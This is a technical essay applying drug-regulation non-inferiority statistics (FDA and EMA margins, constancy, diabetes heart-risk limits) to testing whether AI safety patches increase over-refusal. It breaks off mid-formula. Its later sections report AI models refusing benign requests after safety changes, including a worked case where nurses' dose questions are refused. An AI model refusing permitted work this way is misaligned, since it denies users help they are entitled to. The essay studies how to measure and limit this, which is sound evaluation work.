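The FDA used it to judge reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier placebo trials a similar drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval whose lower end was 2.1. The agency decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit. The company therefore had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points over streptokinase, or about ten extra deaths per thousand patients, while a smaller increase was tolerable. It did so, and the FDA approved reteplase. The test allowed a 5% risk of false approval, twice the usual level.

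The blood thinner ximelagatran failed its trial against warfarin, the standard drug. Six earlier trials, published between 1989 and 1993, had compared warfarin with a placebo in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Pooled, they showed that warfarin cut the rate of strokes and similar events to 36% of the placebo rate, with an interval from 25% to 53%. At the pessimistic end of that interval, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1/0.527 ≈ 1.90, which is M1. M2 was half of M1, and halving a ratio means taking its square root, so M2 was about 1.38. In the new trial, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval extended past both margins, so ximelagatran might have been no better than a placebo.

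### The synthesis method

The fixed-margin method uses the past trials only to set the margin, while the synthesis method combines the past and new trials in a single calculation. Let d be the new drug's advantage over the old one in the new trial, and e the old drug's advantage over a placebo in the past trials. Their sum, d + e, estimates the new drug's advantage over a placebo, even though the new trial had no placebo group.

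A company that uses the fixed-margin method with the full M1 needs the lower end of the interval for d to be above minus the lower end of the interval for e:

d − 1.96 × SE(d) > −(e − 1.96 × SE(e)),

where SE is the standard error. Rearranged, this is

d + e − 1.96 × (SE(d) + SE(e)) > 0.

The method therefore adds the two standard errors. But the errors in two separate sets of trials are independent and will often partly cancel, so the proper standard error of the sum is smaller. The synthesis method uses that one:

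d + e − 1.96 × √(SE(d)² + SE(e)²) > 0.

In the European Medicines Agency's example, d is 5 with a standard error of 3.06, and e is 13 with a standard error of 1.53. Both methods estimate that the new drug beats a placebo by 18 units. The fixed-margin interval is 9.0 to 27.0 and the synthesis interval is 11.3 to 24.7.

To check that the new drug keeps at least 60% of the old one's benefit, the company counts only 40% of that benefit, the most the new drug may lose. The sum becomes 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2, with an interval of 4.1 to 16.3. The whole interval is above zero, so the drug passes again.

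The fixed-margin method is much stricter than the synthesis method. If the new drug is no better than a placebo, then with these standard errors the synthesis method would approve it 2.5% of the time, as intended, while the fixed-margin method with the full M1 would approve it only about 0.4% of the time. The extra strictness gives some protection if the old drug has become less effective since the past trials. Its benefit could have shrunk by about 2.3 units before the fixed-margin method's risk of approving a useless drug rose to 2.5%.

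A drawback of the synthesis method is that it never produces a margin in units, such as points on a pain scale. The company fixes only a percentage, so a doctor reading the plan beforehand cannot judge whether a 4-point loss would be tolerable.

The two agencies draw nearly opposite conclusions from this. The FDA prefers the fixed margin for M1, where it wants extra caution, and accepts the synthesis method for M2. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) might accept the synthesis method as evidence that a drug beats a placebo, given a good justification and a preserved fraction well above zero. But it thinks that a clinical judgment about an acceptable loss only makes sense with a fixed margin. The agencies differ because the FDA usually defines an acceptable loss as a share of the old drug's benefit, which the synthesis method can test directly, while the EMA defines it as an amount that patients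 would notice.

### Constancy

Both methods rely on what regulators call the constancy assumption, that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in past ones. In the European example, the company takes the old drug's benefit to be at least 10 units. If medical care has improved and the benefit is now only 5, a new drug that is 4 units worse keeps only a fifth of that benefit. If the benefit is now 3, a useless drug is only 3 units worse than the old one, which is within the margin, so it will probably pass if the trial is large enough.

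A drug's benefit might change as standard care changes. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, heart failure drugs that were shown to work before two other kinds of medicine became part of standard care. Nobody knows whether they add as much benefit when patients also take those medicines. A drug's benefit might also change because trials enroll different patients and define outcomes differently.

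It also matters whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. Suppose 80% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients used to get worse, a difference of 20 points. Care improves, and the figures fall to 20% and 15%. The drug still prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes, but the difference is now 5 points, so a 20-point margin could accept a new drug that is worse than no treatment. Deaths among untreated patients were similarly falling when the FDA was assessing clot-dissolving drugs, so it moved from differences to ratios. For tenecteplase, which followed reteplase, the old drug had cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the placebo risk. Keeping half of that reduction meant a risk of at most 0.89 of the placebo risk, so the limit for the ratio of new to old was 0.89/0.78 ≈ 1.14. The upper confidence limit in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

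Past trials sometimes give some indication of whether constancy is plausible. One of the six warfarin trials enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Their yearly event rate on a placebo was 13.3%, compared with 3% to 8% in the other trials, yet warfarin reduced it by a similar proportion. The results for aspirin after a heart attack are discouraging. In five trials from the 1970s and 1980, death rates were 17% to 30% lower on aspirin than on a placebo, but in the sixth and largest trial, the death rate was 12% higher on aspirin. The FDA concluded that no company could use aspirin as the active control in a non-inferiority trial on deaths after a heart attack, because nobody could say what its benefit was.

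Patrick Phillips, who spoke about non-inferiority at a clinical trials meeting in 2026, called it "highly implausible" that a new trial would resemble the old ones in all respects. Taken literally, that is hard to dispute. Regulators allow for the differences by setting a smaller margin. With a margin of 4 instead of 10, the old drug's benefit could fall by more than half and a passing drug would still be better than nothing. Whether the margin is small enough is a guess, and the FDA admits that the uncertainty about whether the old drug's effect has stayed constant is largely impossible to quantify.

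### What the European draft would forbid

The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (October 2025) would replace a 2000 paper on switching between superiority and non-inferiority and a 2005 guideline on choosing the margin. Public consultation closed on 31 May 2026. The guideline's page still listed it as a draft in August 2026, so its rules may change.

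Small margins need large trials, so a company may be tempted to choose its margin based on how many patients it can afford to enroll. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to set "an arbitrary achievable margin" in this way. If no feasible trial can exclude an important loss, the company should say so. The FDA is more accommodating and acknowledges that heart drug trials seldom require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's benefit, even where a stricter margin might make clinical sense, because the trials would be too large to run. This approach gets more drugs tested, but a reader can't tell from a 50% margin whether doctors thought that loss acceptable or a stricter margin would have required too many patients.

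The draft also strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial has begun to produce results. A company whose confidence interval reaches −5.5 can always find an argument for a margin of 6, but it will struggle to convince anyone that it would have made the same argument before seeing the results. For the same reason, a company should not relabel a failed superiority trial as a non-inferiority trial.

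The agency's third rule is that a company can't justify a margin clinically just by setting it at a fraction of the old drug's benefit. Suppose an antibiotic cures 90% of patients with an infection that only 10% survive without treatment. Half of its benefit is 40 percentage points, and no doctor would accept a new antibiotic that let 40 more patients in every hundred die. A company can use a fraction as a precaution when it wants to show that the new drug beats a placebo. To argue that a loss of benefit is acceptable, it has to consider what matters to patients. The agency suggests looking at earlier trials in which doctors judged a difference of a given size irrelevant, and asking specialists and patient representatives. It also wants the margin to be considerably smaller than the benefit of the weakest treatment that doctors still consider effective.

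The last rule is the most relevant to safety patches, which are meant to improve safety but may reduce helpfulness. A company that expects its drug to be safer than the old one may ask for a wider margin on effectiveness. The European Medicines Agency would not allow this at the planning stage, because the advantage is still an assumption. The company should instead include the expected advantage in the plan as a second claim and test it. If the advantage is confirmed, the agency can then decide that it outweighs a modest loss of effectiveness. The FDA does allow a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important advantage, although one passage of its guidance refers to an advantage the drug "were shown to have".

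The European position protects against a company that justifies a wider margin with a benefit that never appears. But if everyone agrees that a safer drug would be worth a loss of 6 units, a trial with a margin of 4 may fail a drug that everyone would want. The agency would then have to use its judgment to approve the drug after seeing the results, which fixed rules are meant to avoid. A plan that allowed the wider margin only if the safety claim also passed its own test would address most of the European objection to widening it.

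### The industry's objections

The FDA's 2016 guidance began as a draft in 2010, and industry statisticians reacted with hostility. *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials* (Huitfeldt and Hummel, 2011) presented the criticisms of the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI), whose member associations had more than 2,000 statisticians.

Their main complaint was a double standard. A company that tests its drug against a placebo only has to show a benefit above zero, while one that tests against an active control must also satisfy M2 by showing that its drug keeps much of the control's benefit. EFSPI wanted M1 to be enough. The statisticians argued that if society wants new drugs to be nearly as good as old ones, the requirement should apply wherever an effective treatment exists, whichever kind of trial the company runs.

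They added that approval could depend on which drug came first. They credited this argument to a white paper by an expert team from PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, which also called for a single standard of evidence. Suppose the new drug in the European example does better than the old one by 1 unit instead of 5, with the same standard error. The interval is about −5 to 7, so the drug fails with a margin of 4. Yet by the fixed-margin calculation it beats a placebo by 14 units, with an interval from 5 to 23. It almost certainly works, and the best estimate is that it works slightly better than the old one. If it had come first and been tested against a placebo, the regulator would have approved it, and the older drug might then have failed.

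EFSPI also objected to the fixed-margin method itself, which treats the worst end of the historical interval as a known number and is therefore stricter than the stated error rate implies. In its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, EFSPI asked why the agency would accept the synthesis method for M2 but reject it for M1, since the method must be either valid or not. It also pointed out that M2 depends on clinical judgment, so companies with different advisers will arrive at different margins. Huitfeldt and Hummel feared that many effective drugs would never reach patients because the agency cared so much more about false approvals than about false rejections.

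Critics also raised a legal objection. US drug law requires a drug to be effective, and they said that M2 amounted to a comparative effectiveness requirement that Congress had never passed. The FDA replied in 2016 by quoting a 1995 policy statement from President Clinton and Vice President Gore, which said that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease can kill or cause irreversible harm, or is serious and contagious. A policy statement is weaker than a statute, but this one covers most of the diseases for which companies have to use non-inferiority trials.

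The FDA answers the charge of a double standard by pointing out that these trials are run because the existing drug does patients too much good to withhold it and give them a placebo. It would be odd, then, to approve a new drug that loses most of that benefit. This argument seems right for heart attacks and strokes. It is less convincing where a company could have run a placebo trial and chose not to, and in those cases EFSPI reasonably objects that the design of the trial should not set the standard.

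In the final version, the FDA kept both margins and still preferred the fixed-margin method for M1. It had a coherent reason for treating the two differently. M1 is used to decide whether a drug has any effect, so the agency wants protection in case the constancy assumption fails. M2 is already a matter of judgment, so using a more efficient method and tolerating near misses do less harm there. The FDA also conceded a statistical error that EFSPI had complained about: the draft had confused a drug's true effect with the effect observed in a particular trial.

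According to Huitfeldt and Hummel, the older European guideline rejected margins based on a proportion of the old drug's benefit, even for showing that a new drug beats a placebo. The new draft accepts such margins for that purpose, which brings it closer to the FDA's position.

### Antibiotics and telithromycin

Antibiotic trials commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points. Whether that margin is sensible depends on how patients would do without treatment, and for many infections nobody has run a placebo trial to find out.

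To set the margin for bacterial pneumonia, the FDA used hospital records from as early as 1929. In two large collections, 41% and 31% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those who received early antibiotics. A third collection, from 1952 to 1962, had only 17 untreated patients, of whom 82% died. None of these data come from randomized trials, and care has improved greatly since, but the difference in death rates is so large that the FDA was confident a drug within 10 percentage points of a modern antibiotic would be far better than no treatment.

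That settles M1, and the FDA also considers 10 points an acceptable M2 for deaths from pneumonia, based on clinical judgment. This is nearly ten times the margin it applied to reteplase, where the outcome was also death. The European warning applies here because a drug's very large benefit doesn't by itself make a large loss of that benefit acceptable.

For milder infections, even M1 is doubtful. In the FDA's example, 40% of patients recover on their own and 55% recover with the drug. A 15-point margin would not be reasonable, because a slightly different definition of the disease could account for the whole gap.

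Telithromycin, sold as Ketek, ran into this problem. The FDA approved it in April 2004 and removed two of its uses, bacterial sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, in February 2007, according to the agency's *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)*. Many patients with either condition get better without treatment. In December 2006, most of the agency's advisers had concluded that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks for these two uses, according to MDedge's *FDA Scraps Two Ketek Indications*. FDAnews' *FDA Limits Use, Strengthens Warnings on Ketek Labeling* adds that the advisers had questioned the company's use of non-inferiority trials to prove that the drug worked.

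Regulators also had to consider telithromycin's harms. By then doctors had reported life-threatening liver damage, and the drug could be fatal to people with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. It stayed on the market for pneumonia, where antibiotics plainly save lives. For sinusitis, the trials had shown that it was about as good as another antibiotic, which might itself have been doing very little. Its benefit could therefore have been close to zero, which made even rare liver failures a serious concern.

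Industry and patient advocates have both objected to the antibiotic rules since. In 2013 PhRMA complained that the FDA had come to rely too heavily on superiority trials, according to RAPS's *PhRMA to FDA Antibiotic Guidance Focuses Too Much*. In 2020 the National Center for Health Research (NCHR), a patient-oriented research group, made the opposite complaint, arguing that a 10% margin could leave one patient in ten with a less effective drug and that successive approvals could add up to a large decline (the problem of creep). One in ten is the worst case the margin permits, and a drug whose true loss was that large would pass only 2.5% of the time.

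### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

Telithromycin's margins concerned effectiveness, but regulators have also used the same statistics to limit harm. Nam's *Clinical Trial for Antidiabetic Drugs* reports that a pooled analysis in 2007 suggested the diabetes drug rosiglitazone carried an unacceptable risk to the heart. Companies had won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, although heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes.

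The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) introduced two limits for the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company generally did not need another trial.

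The reason for having two stages becomes clear from the number of events each limit requires. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly 2/√E, where E is the total number of events. For a drug that does not change the risk, a company that wants 90% power therefore needs

E ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)².

A trial needs about 120 heart attacks, strokes and deaths to test a limit of 1.8, and about 610 to test a limit of 1.3. Waiting for 610 events before approval would have delayed every new diabetes drug by years. The looser limit quickly ruled out a large increase in risk, and the stricter one was tested while patients were already using the drug. The FDA did not explain in the guidance why it chose 1.8 and 1.3. If the ordinary rate was 2% a year, a ratio of 1.3 would mean six extra events a year per thousand patients.

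The FDA warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the interval passed by ending below 1.8. An interval centred on 1.5 that ends below 1.8 starts at about 1.25 or higher, so such a drug has almost certainly raised the risk. The agency accepts that a drug can be significantly less effective than the old one and still pass, but it did not fully extend that reasoning to heart attacks. Spotify is similarly reluctant with product changes and blocks any that make a metric significantly worse.

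The limits lasted a little over eleven years. In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers about the future of both limits, and it withdrew the 2008 guidance when it issued the draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the large heart trials that companies had run in response to the 2008 guidance had found an increased risk of heart attacks or similar events. Some had found a reduced risk, and the FDA went on to approve drugs such as Jardiance and Victoza for preventing cardiovascular deaths, according to RAPS's *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for New Type 2 Diabetes*.

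The FDA proposed replacing the ratios with minimum amounts of patient exposure to the drug. A company's late-stage trials should include at least 4,000 patient-years of use, with 1,500 patients treated for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. The patients should include at least 600 with heart disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease. The advisers had wanted the need for further trials after approval to depend on warning signs from each drug's development, instead of on one rule for all drugs.

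No drug breached the limits in a way that revealed a danger, but this doesn't show that the limits were a mistake. The trials don't include any risky drugs that companies may have dropped early because they expected them to exceed the limits. The trials also produced evidence that some of these drugs protect the heart, which nobody would have collected otherwise. A margin can be right when little is known about a risk and still become too expensive to keep after a dozen years of results.

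The FDA's 2016 guidance covers non-inferiority trials meant to show effectiveness, and the agency states that it makes no recommendations there about using them to judge safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft does cover safety. It allows a company to try to show that its drug does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount compared with an active control, a placebo or no treatment. The company must base the margin on a clinical argument about how much extra risk is acceptable.

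### What has no counterpart in a model release

Many of these methods exist because doctors can't give a placebo to people who are seriously ill. But a developer that wants to replace an expensive filter with a cheaper one can test the model on the same harmful prompts with the old filter, the new filter and no filter, in a closed test where nobody receives the answers. This is the three-arm trial that the European Medicines Agency considers ideal. It measures the old filter's benefit directly, so the developer doesn't need a historical estimate, a constancy assumption or a synthesis method.

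M1 has almost no use for over-refusal, because nobody doubts that the patched chatbot is better than no chatbot. The reference chatbot answers 96% of benign requests, and the equivalent of a placebo is a chatbot that answers none, so M1 would be 96 percentage points. The FDA's customary half would then allow the patched version to refuse about half of the benign requests from nurses and security analysts. The developer still has to set M2, the largest acceptable loss of helpfulness, and taking a fraction of M1 doesn't help with that.

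Patients in drug trials may stop taking their pills, switch to other drugs or drop out, and each of these can make two treatments look more alike than they are. The European draft discusses at length how to handle these problems. A fixed set of prompts has no dropouts, and the model can answer every prompt both with and without the patch, whereas a trial can't test two drugs separately on the same heart attack.

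The FDA's practical reason for allowing wide margins also mostly doesn't apply to AI patches. Halving the margin requires four times the sample size, which is inconvenient for a developer running prompts but can make a heart drug trial infeasible.

A drug company has to persuade an agency that did not develop the drug and will not profit from it. An AI developer that writes its own acceptance criterion can also rewrite it, with no one to object. The developer would have to invite objections itself, for instance by publishing the margin and the reasons for it before running the test.

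## Benchmark comparisons: how many prompts a no-loss claim needs

A developer planning a release test has to guess how many verdicts will change between the two versions, and published comparisons of language models are the obvious source for a figure. The best data are about compressed models, not safety patches. Compression usually means storing a model's internal numbers with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. Like the developer of a patch, the developer of a compressed model wants to claim that users lose nothing important. But compression slightly alters the whole model, while a patch targets particular requests, and compression studies mostly count correct exam answers instead of refusals.

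### Detecting a small loss

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test to detect only losses. The p-value is the exact probability of at least as many losses as observed if gains and losses were equally likely.

One of their examples is a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On 25,282 benchmark questions, its accuracy was 0.79 percentage points lower than the original's. About 9% of the answers changed, with roughly 1,240 going from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than twice in 100,000 tries (p = 0.0000169). Pairing the two models' answers by question gives a 95% interval for the loss of about 0.4 to 1.2 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would have widened the interval to about −0.1 to 1.7, which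 includes zero, so the test would not have detected the loss.

The test also detected an even smaller loss, of 0.29 points, in a compressed version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B (p = 0.0251). The researchers counted this as significant at the 5% level, but it would just miss the 2.5% level used in the worked release test. They also flag a model if any of three related tests is significant, so the false alarm rate could in theory reach 15%.

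A test for detecting a loss can't show that the loss is small. The compressed Llama-3.1 8B is almost certainly worse than the original, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points and fail one with a margin of 1. It is more tempting to make the opposite mistake and treat a non-significant loss as no loss. A compressed version of Mistral Small, another open model, lost 0.09 points, which was not significant. With this many questions, the confidence interval for the loss extends to about 0.4 points, so the developer could rule out a loss of 1 point. With only 500 questions, the interval for the same loss would have reached about 2.4 points.

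Some of a model's answers change between runs even without a patch. In one experiment, running the same model twice with the same command changed 1.3% of the answers, and moving it to different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%, because of tiny rounding errors. A developer should therefore run the reference model twice and compare the results before testing a patch. If its verdicts on benign prompts also changed at a rate of 1.3%, even a patch with no effect would need about 1,400 prompts for a 90% chance of passing a no-loss test with a 1-point margin.

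To save money, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change, since unchanged answers contribute nothing to McNemar's test. They had the model answer each of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness, then dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions still accounted for 86% to 89% of the answers that two kinds of compression had changed.

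This advice is risky for a safety patch. A patch can make a chatbot consistently refuse prompts it used to answer reliably, so the prompts that the reference chatbot always answers are among those the developer most needs to keep. Even with compression, 11% to 14% of the changes were on dropped questions. The margin would also have to change. If the developer keeps half of the prompts, including every one that changes, a 1-point rise in over-refusal on the full set becomes a 2-point rise on the smaller one. A trimmed set is useful for quick checks while building a patch, but the release test should use the full set.

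### Matching scores can hide changed answers

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons in which an original model and a compressed version answered the same questions. The median share of answers that changed between right and wrong, called churn or discordance, was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two versions had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, a 198-question geography test, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

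The factor of five grows on a longer test, because the share of changed answers stays about the same while chance differences in the score shrink. In one of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested, 8.7% of the answers changed and the score moved by 0.04 points, a ratio of more than 200.

Singh then checked how many comparisons could settle whether the two versions were equivalent to within 2 points:

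| | Compressions of 2023-era models by volunteers | Newer compressions by one company |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Shown to be equivalent | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer methods changed only about a third as many answers, yet a larger share of their comparisons were inconclusive, because far fewer had a difference large enough to detect. These shares depend heavily on the number of questions in each test. Most of the comparisons cover a single subject from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with an average of about 250 per subject. A developer who splits a benign test set by profession will also have too few prompts in each group to settle many comparisons.

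Two compressed models can be even harder to tell apart. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the median churn was 12.7 times the net change. Both methods use a sample of text to tune the compression, and changing only that sample reversed which method did better in five of the eight cases. Safety training also involves random choices. A developer who retrains a patch with the same recipe should test it again, because the earlier result applies to the earlier model.

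### Claims without margins

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Of 17 claims from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, 16 met the audit's rules for inclusion. None of the 16 sources stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible. Ten used only words such as "matches", and the other six gave a measured result but no threshold. None released question-by-question results for the benchmarks behind its claim, so nobody else could run the paired test.

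Most of the tests were large enough. Singh could assess 11 of the claims at a margin of 2 points, and ten of those had been tested on more questions than the calculation required. The exception was in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method. That paper used 1,838 questions, and about 2,010 were needed. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and many are probably true.

Results are easy to mistake for margins. Singh first applied the 2-point margin throughout and found one undersized claim. Singh then treated the largest loss each source reported as that source's margin, which raised the count to five, but later withdrew that analysis because none of the sources had adopted those figures as limits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles similar numbers better. It reports the smallest margin each result would have passed, but calls these figures "exclusion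 bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence.

Singh proposes a reporting standard with five requirements:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired test at that margin.
3. Report churn next to the net change.
4. Compare the number of questions with the number required.
5. Release the question-by-question results.

All five would suit safety patches. The last is awkward for harmful prompts, because a model's answers may contain dangerous instructions, but others can repeat the paired test using only the verdicts. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) plan to publish the verdict on every response and share the responses only on request.

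### Correcting the published sample sizes

Singh's table of required sample sizes is the most useful part of the work for planning, but it needs a correction. It is meant to give the number of questions for an equivalence test with a 5% error rate and 80% power, assuming no true difference. The formula behind it is the one for a one-sided test, though, so an equivalence test of the printed size has only about 60% power. To get 80%, the developer has to multiply the printed figures by

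(1.645 + 1.282)² / (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 1.385.

For MMLU at a margin of 2 points, this raises the requirement from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

The printed figures are correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test, which is the kind a developer needs for over-refusal. The worked release test uses a stricter standard, which requires about 1.7 times as many questions.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | One-sided, 5% error, 80% power (as printed) | Two-sided equivalence, 5% error, 80% power | One-sided, 2.5% error, 90% power |
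|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 1,270 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,010 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 3,680 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 3,150 |

All of these counts are for a 2-point margin and no true loss, and a 1-point margin would quadruple them. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because compression changes fewer of its answers.

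The correction also changes the audit's result for the GPTQ claim, which was tested on 1,838 questions. Singh could not classify the claim firmly because it needed only 1,364 questions at the low end of the plausible range of discordance. The corrected figure is about 1,890, so the test is too small across the whole range. The other ten claims still have enough questions.

### How often refusals change

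Developers can't apply these discordance rates directly to refusals. Two chatbots that each refuse 4% of benign prompts can disagree on at most 8% of them, which is below the 12% median for exam answers.

There is less evidence on refusals, and most of it concerns harmful prompts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave seven models 472 harmful requests, each wrapped in instructions not to refuse, then repeated the test on the same models with the requests in a different order. Between 1.7% and 7.6% of the verdicts changed. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with and without access to tools. On one set, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them. Tools clearly made the model less safe overall, but many verdicts changed in the opposite direction.

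For benign prompts, studies often publish only the refusal rates before and after a change. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that a safety change to the open model Mistral-7B raised over-refusal from 1.33% to 1.86% on 913 prompts, or from about 12 refusals to 17. If the changed model refused all of the original 12 prompts, the discordance rate is about 0.5%. If it refused none of them, the rate is about 3.2%. The upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is therefore between about 1.0 and 1.7 percentage points. Readers could calculate it if the paper gave the numbers of newly refused and newly answered prompts.

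### Discordance near the patch's target

A patch aimed at one subject can have a low discordance rate overall but a high one on prompts near that subject. A patch against poisoning advice may change many verdicts on questions about drug doses and hardly any on unrelated questions, such as those about tax returns, and most benign test sets contain far more unrelated questions. Prompts the model was already close to refusing are the most likely to become refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that when a safety intervention made models refuse harmless prompts, those prompts lay closer to the boundary between refusing and answering than the harmless prompts the models still answered.

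Suppose 48 of 3,200 benign prompts are about drug doses, and the patch newly refuses 12 of them. Among the other 3,152, it newly refuses 30 and newly answers 30. Overall, 72 of the 3,200 prompts are discordant (about 2.3%), and over-refusal rises by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The patch therefore passes if the margin allows an increase of up to 1 point. But on the dose prompts, over-refusal rises by 25 points, with an interval from about 13 to 37.

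A nurse would notice the difference immediately, so the developer should build a set of benign prompts close to the target and test it separately. Even 48 prompts are enough to detect a loss this large, but showing that a loss is small takes many more. If a quarter of the verdicts near the target changed, and the gains and losses cancelled out, a test with a 5-point margin would need about 1,050 prompts for 90% power.

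Ordinary model updates show a similar pattern. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked older and newer versions of two small open models the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall but less accurate in physics, and Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but less accurate in law. Performance changed by more than random variation would explain on 21% of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen. For the Llama pair, asking each question only once would have missed 42% of these changes. Prompts near the target are therefore worth asking several times, and Cacioli estimates that three answers per prompt already give a fairly reliable measure.

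### Non-inferiority tests of safety changes

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have set a margin in advance and then used a non-inferiority or equivalence test to show that a safety patch did not raise over-refusal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues came closest, but they tested for harm instead. They studied models that send each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts makes these models faster but can also make them refuse fewer harmful requests. Their remedy, SafeStart, runs the usual number of experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens (words or parts of words), then runs fewer.

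The researchers wrote down the analysis plan on 28 October 2026, before generating responses to the 889 harmful requests in the final test. SafeStart would pass if the upper end of the 90% interval for the rise in harmful answers was below 3 points. Running fewer experts without SafeStart raised harmful answers by 21.4, 5.8 and 10.3 points on three models. With SafeStart, the rises were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points, and it passed on the first and third models. On the second, the estimated rise was below 3 points, but the upper end of the interval was not. The design is a good template, but one weakness is that the researchers had already used a 3-point margin in an earlier part of the study, where they chose it after running two of the models.

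*Stateful CARS* (2026) tests the helpfulness of AI agents that have to follow a policy. The researchers declared beforehand that a loss of 0.10 in average task reward would be too much. They found almost no average difference, but with only 15 tasks the interval ran from −0.089 to +0.100. They ran each task six times but rightly did not count the 90 paired runs as independent evidence. They concluded that a proper test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

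For AI biology assistants, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) selects the strictest filter setting at which the upper confidence limit on interference with legitimate tasks stays below a preset maximum. If no setting qualifies, the procedure reports that the goal is infeasible. A developer could reasonably use both this procedure and a non-inferiority test, since the procedure limits total interference and the test limits the increase over a reference model.

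Other studies measure the loss of helpfulness without setting a limit on it. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tests a safety prompt for medical chatbots. Its prespecified main analysis covers unsafe overconfidence, and its analysis of helpfulness is secondary or exploratory. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports over-refusal after safety training on sets of 250 and 340 benign prompts, with a separate interval for each rate. If 3% of verdicts changed and the true loss was zero, a paired test with 250 prompts would have 90% power only if the allowed loss were at least about 3.5 points.

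Outside safety, researchers have shown that such a test is practical. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests whether training a model with faulty automatic checks makes it less capable. The researchers set a margin of 1.5 points before collecting pilot data. On 292 paired tasks, the loss was 0.20 points with an upper limit of 0.75, so the faulty checks passed. The result was probably this precise with so few tasks because the researchers compared average pass rates and trained five models with each set of checks. With a single verdict per task and 3% discordance, the upper limit would have been about 1.9 points, and the same loss would have failed.

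## Validity studies: whether over-refusal tests and graders can detect the damage

These sample sizes assume that the grader labels every reply correctly and that the benign prompts include some that the patch could make the model refuse. If either assumption fails, a damaging patch can pass even a test with thousands of prompts and a narrow confidence interval.

Drug regulators would say that such a test lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to reveal a difference when one exists. Suppose the nurses in a painkiller trial often enter a middling pain score without asking the patient, which makes the two drugs look more alike than they are. A company trying to show that its drug is better has a reason to train the nurses, because these scores make that harder to show. They also make it easier to show that a drug is no worse. The European Medicines Agency calls it a crucial difference that low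 assay sensitivity raises the risk of falsely concluding non-inferiority but not the risk of falsely concluding superiority.

A safety patch has to pass both a harm test and an over-refusal test. The developer will want to fix an insensitive harm test because it makes the patch look less effective than it is, but has little reason to fix an insensitive over-refusal test, which makes the patch appear not to reduce helpfulness.

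### How grader errors shrink a loss

With thousands of replies to label, developers usually have a program or another AI model decide which ones are refusals. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real refusals that it flags. Its specificity, t, is the share of real answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true refusal rate is p, the grader reports a rate of

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t),

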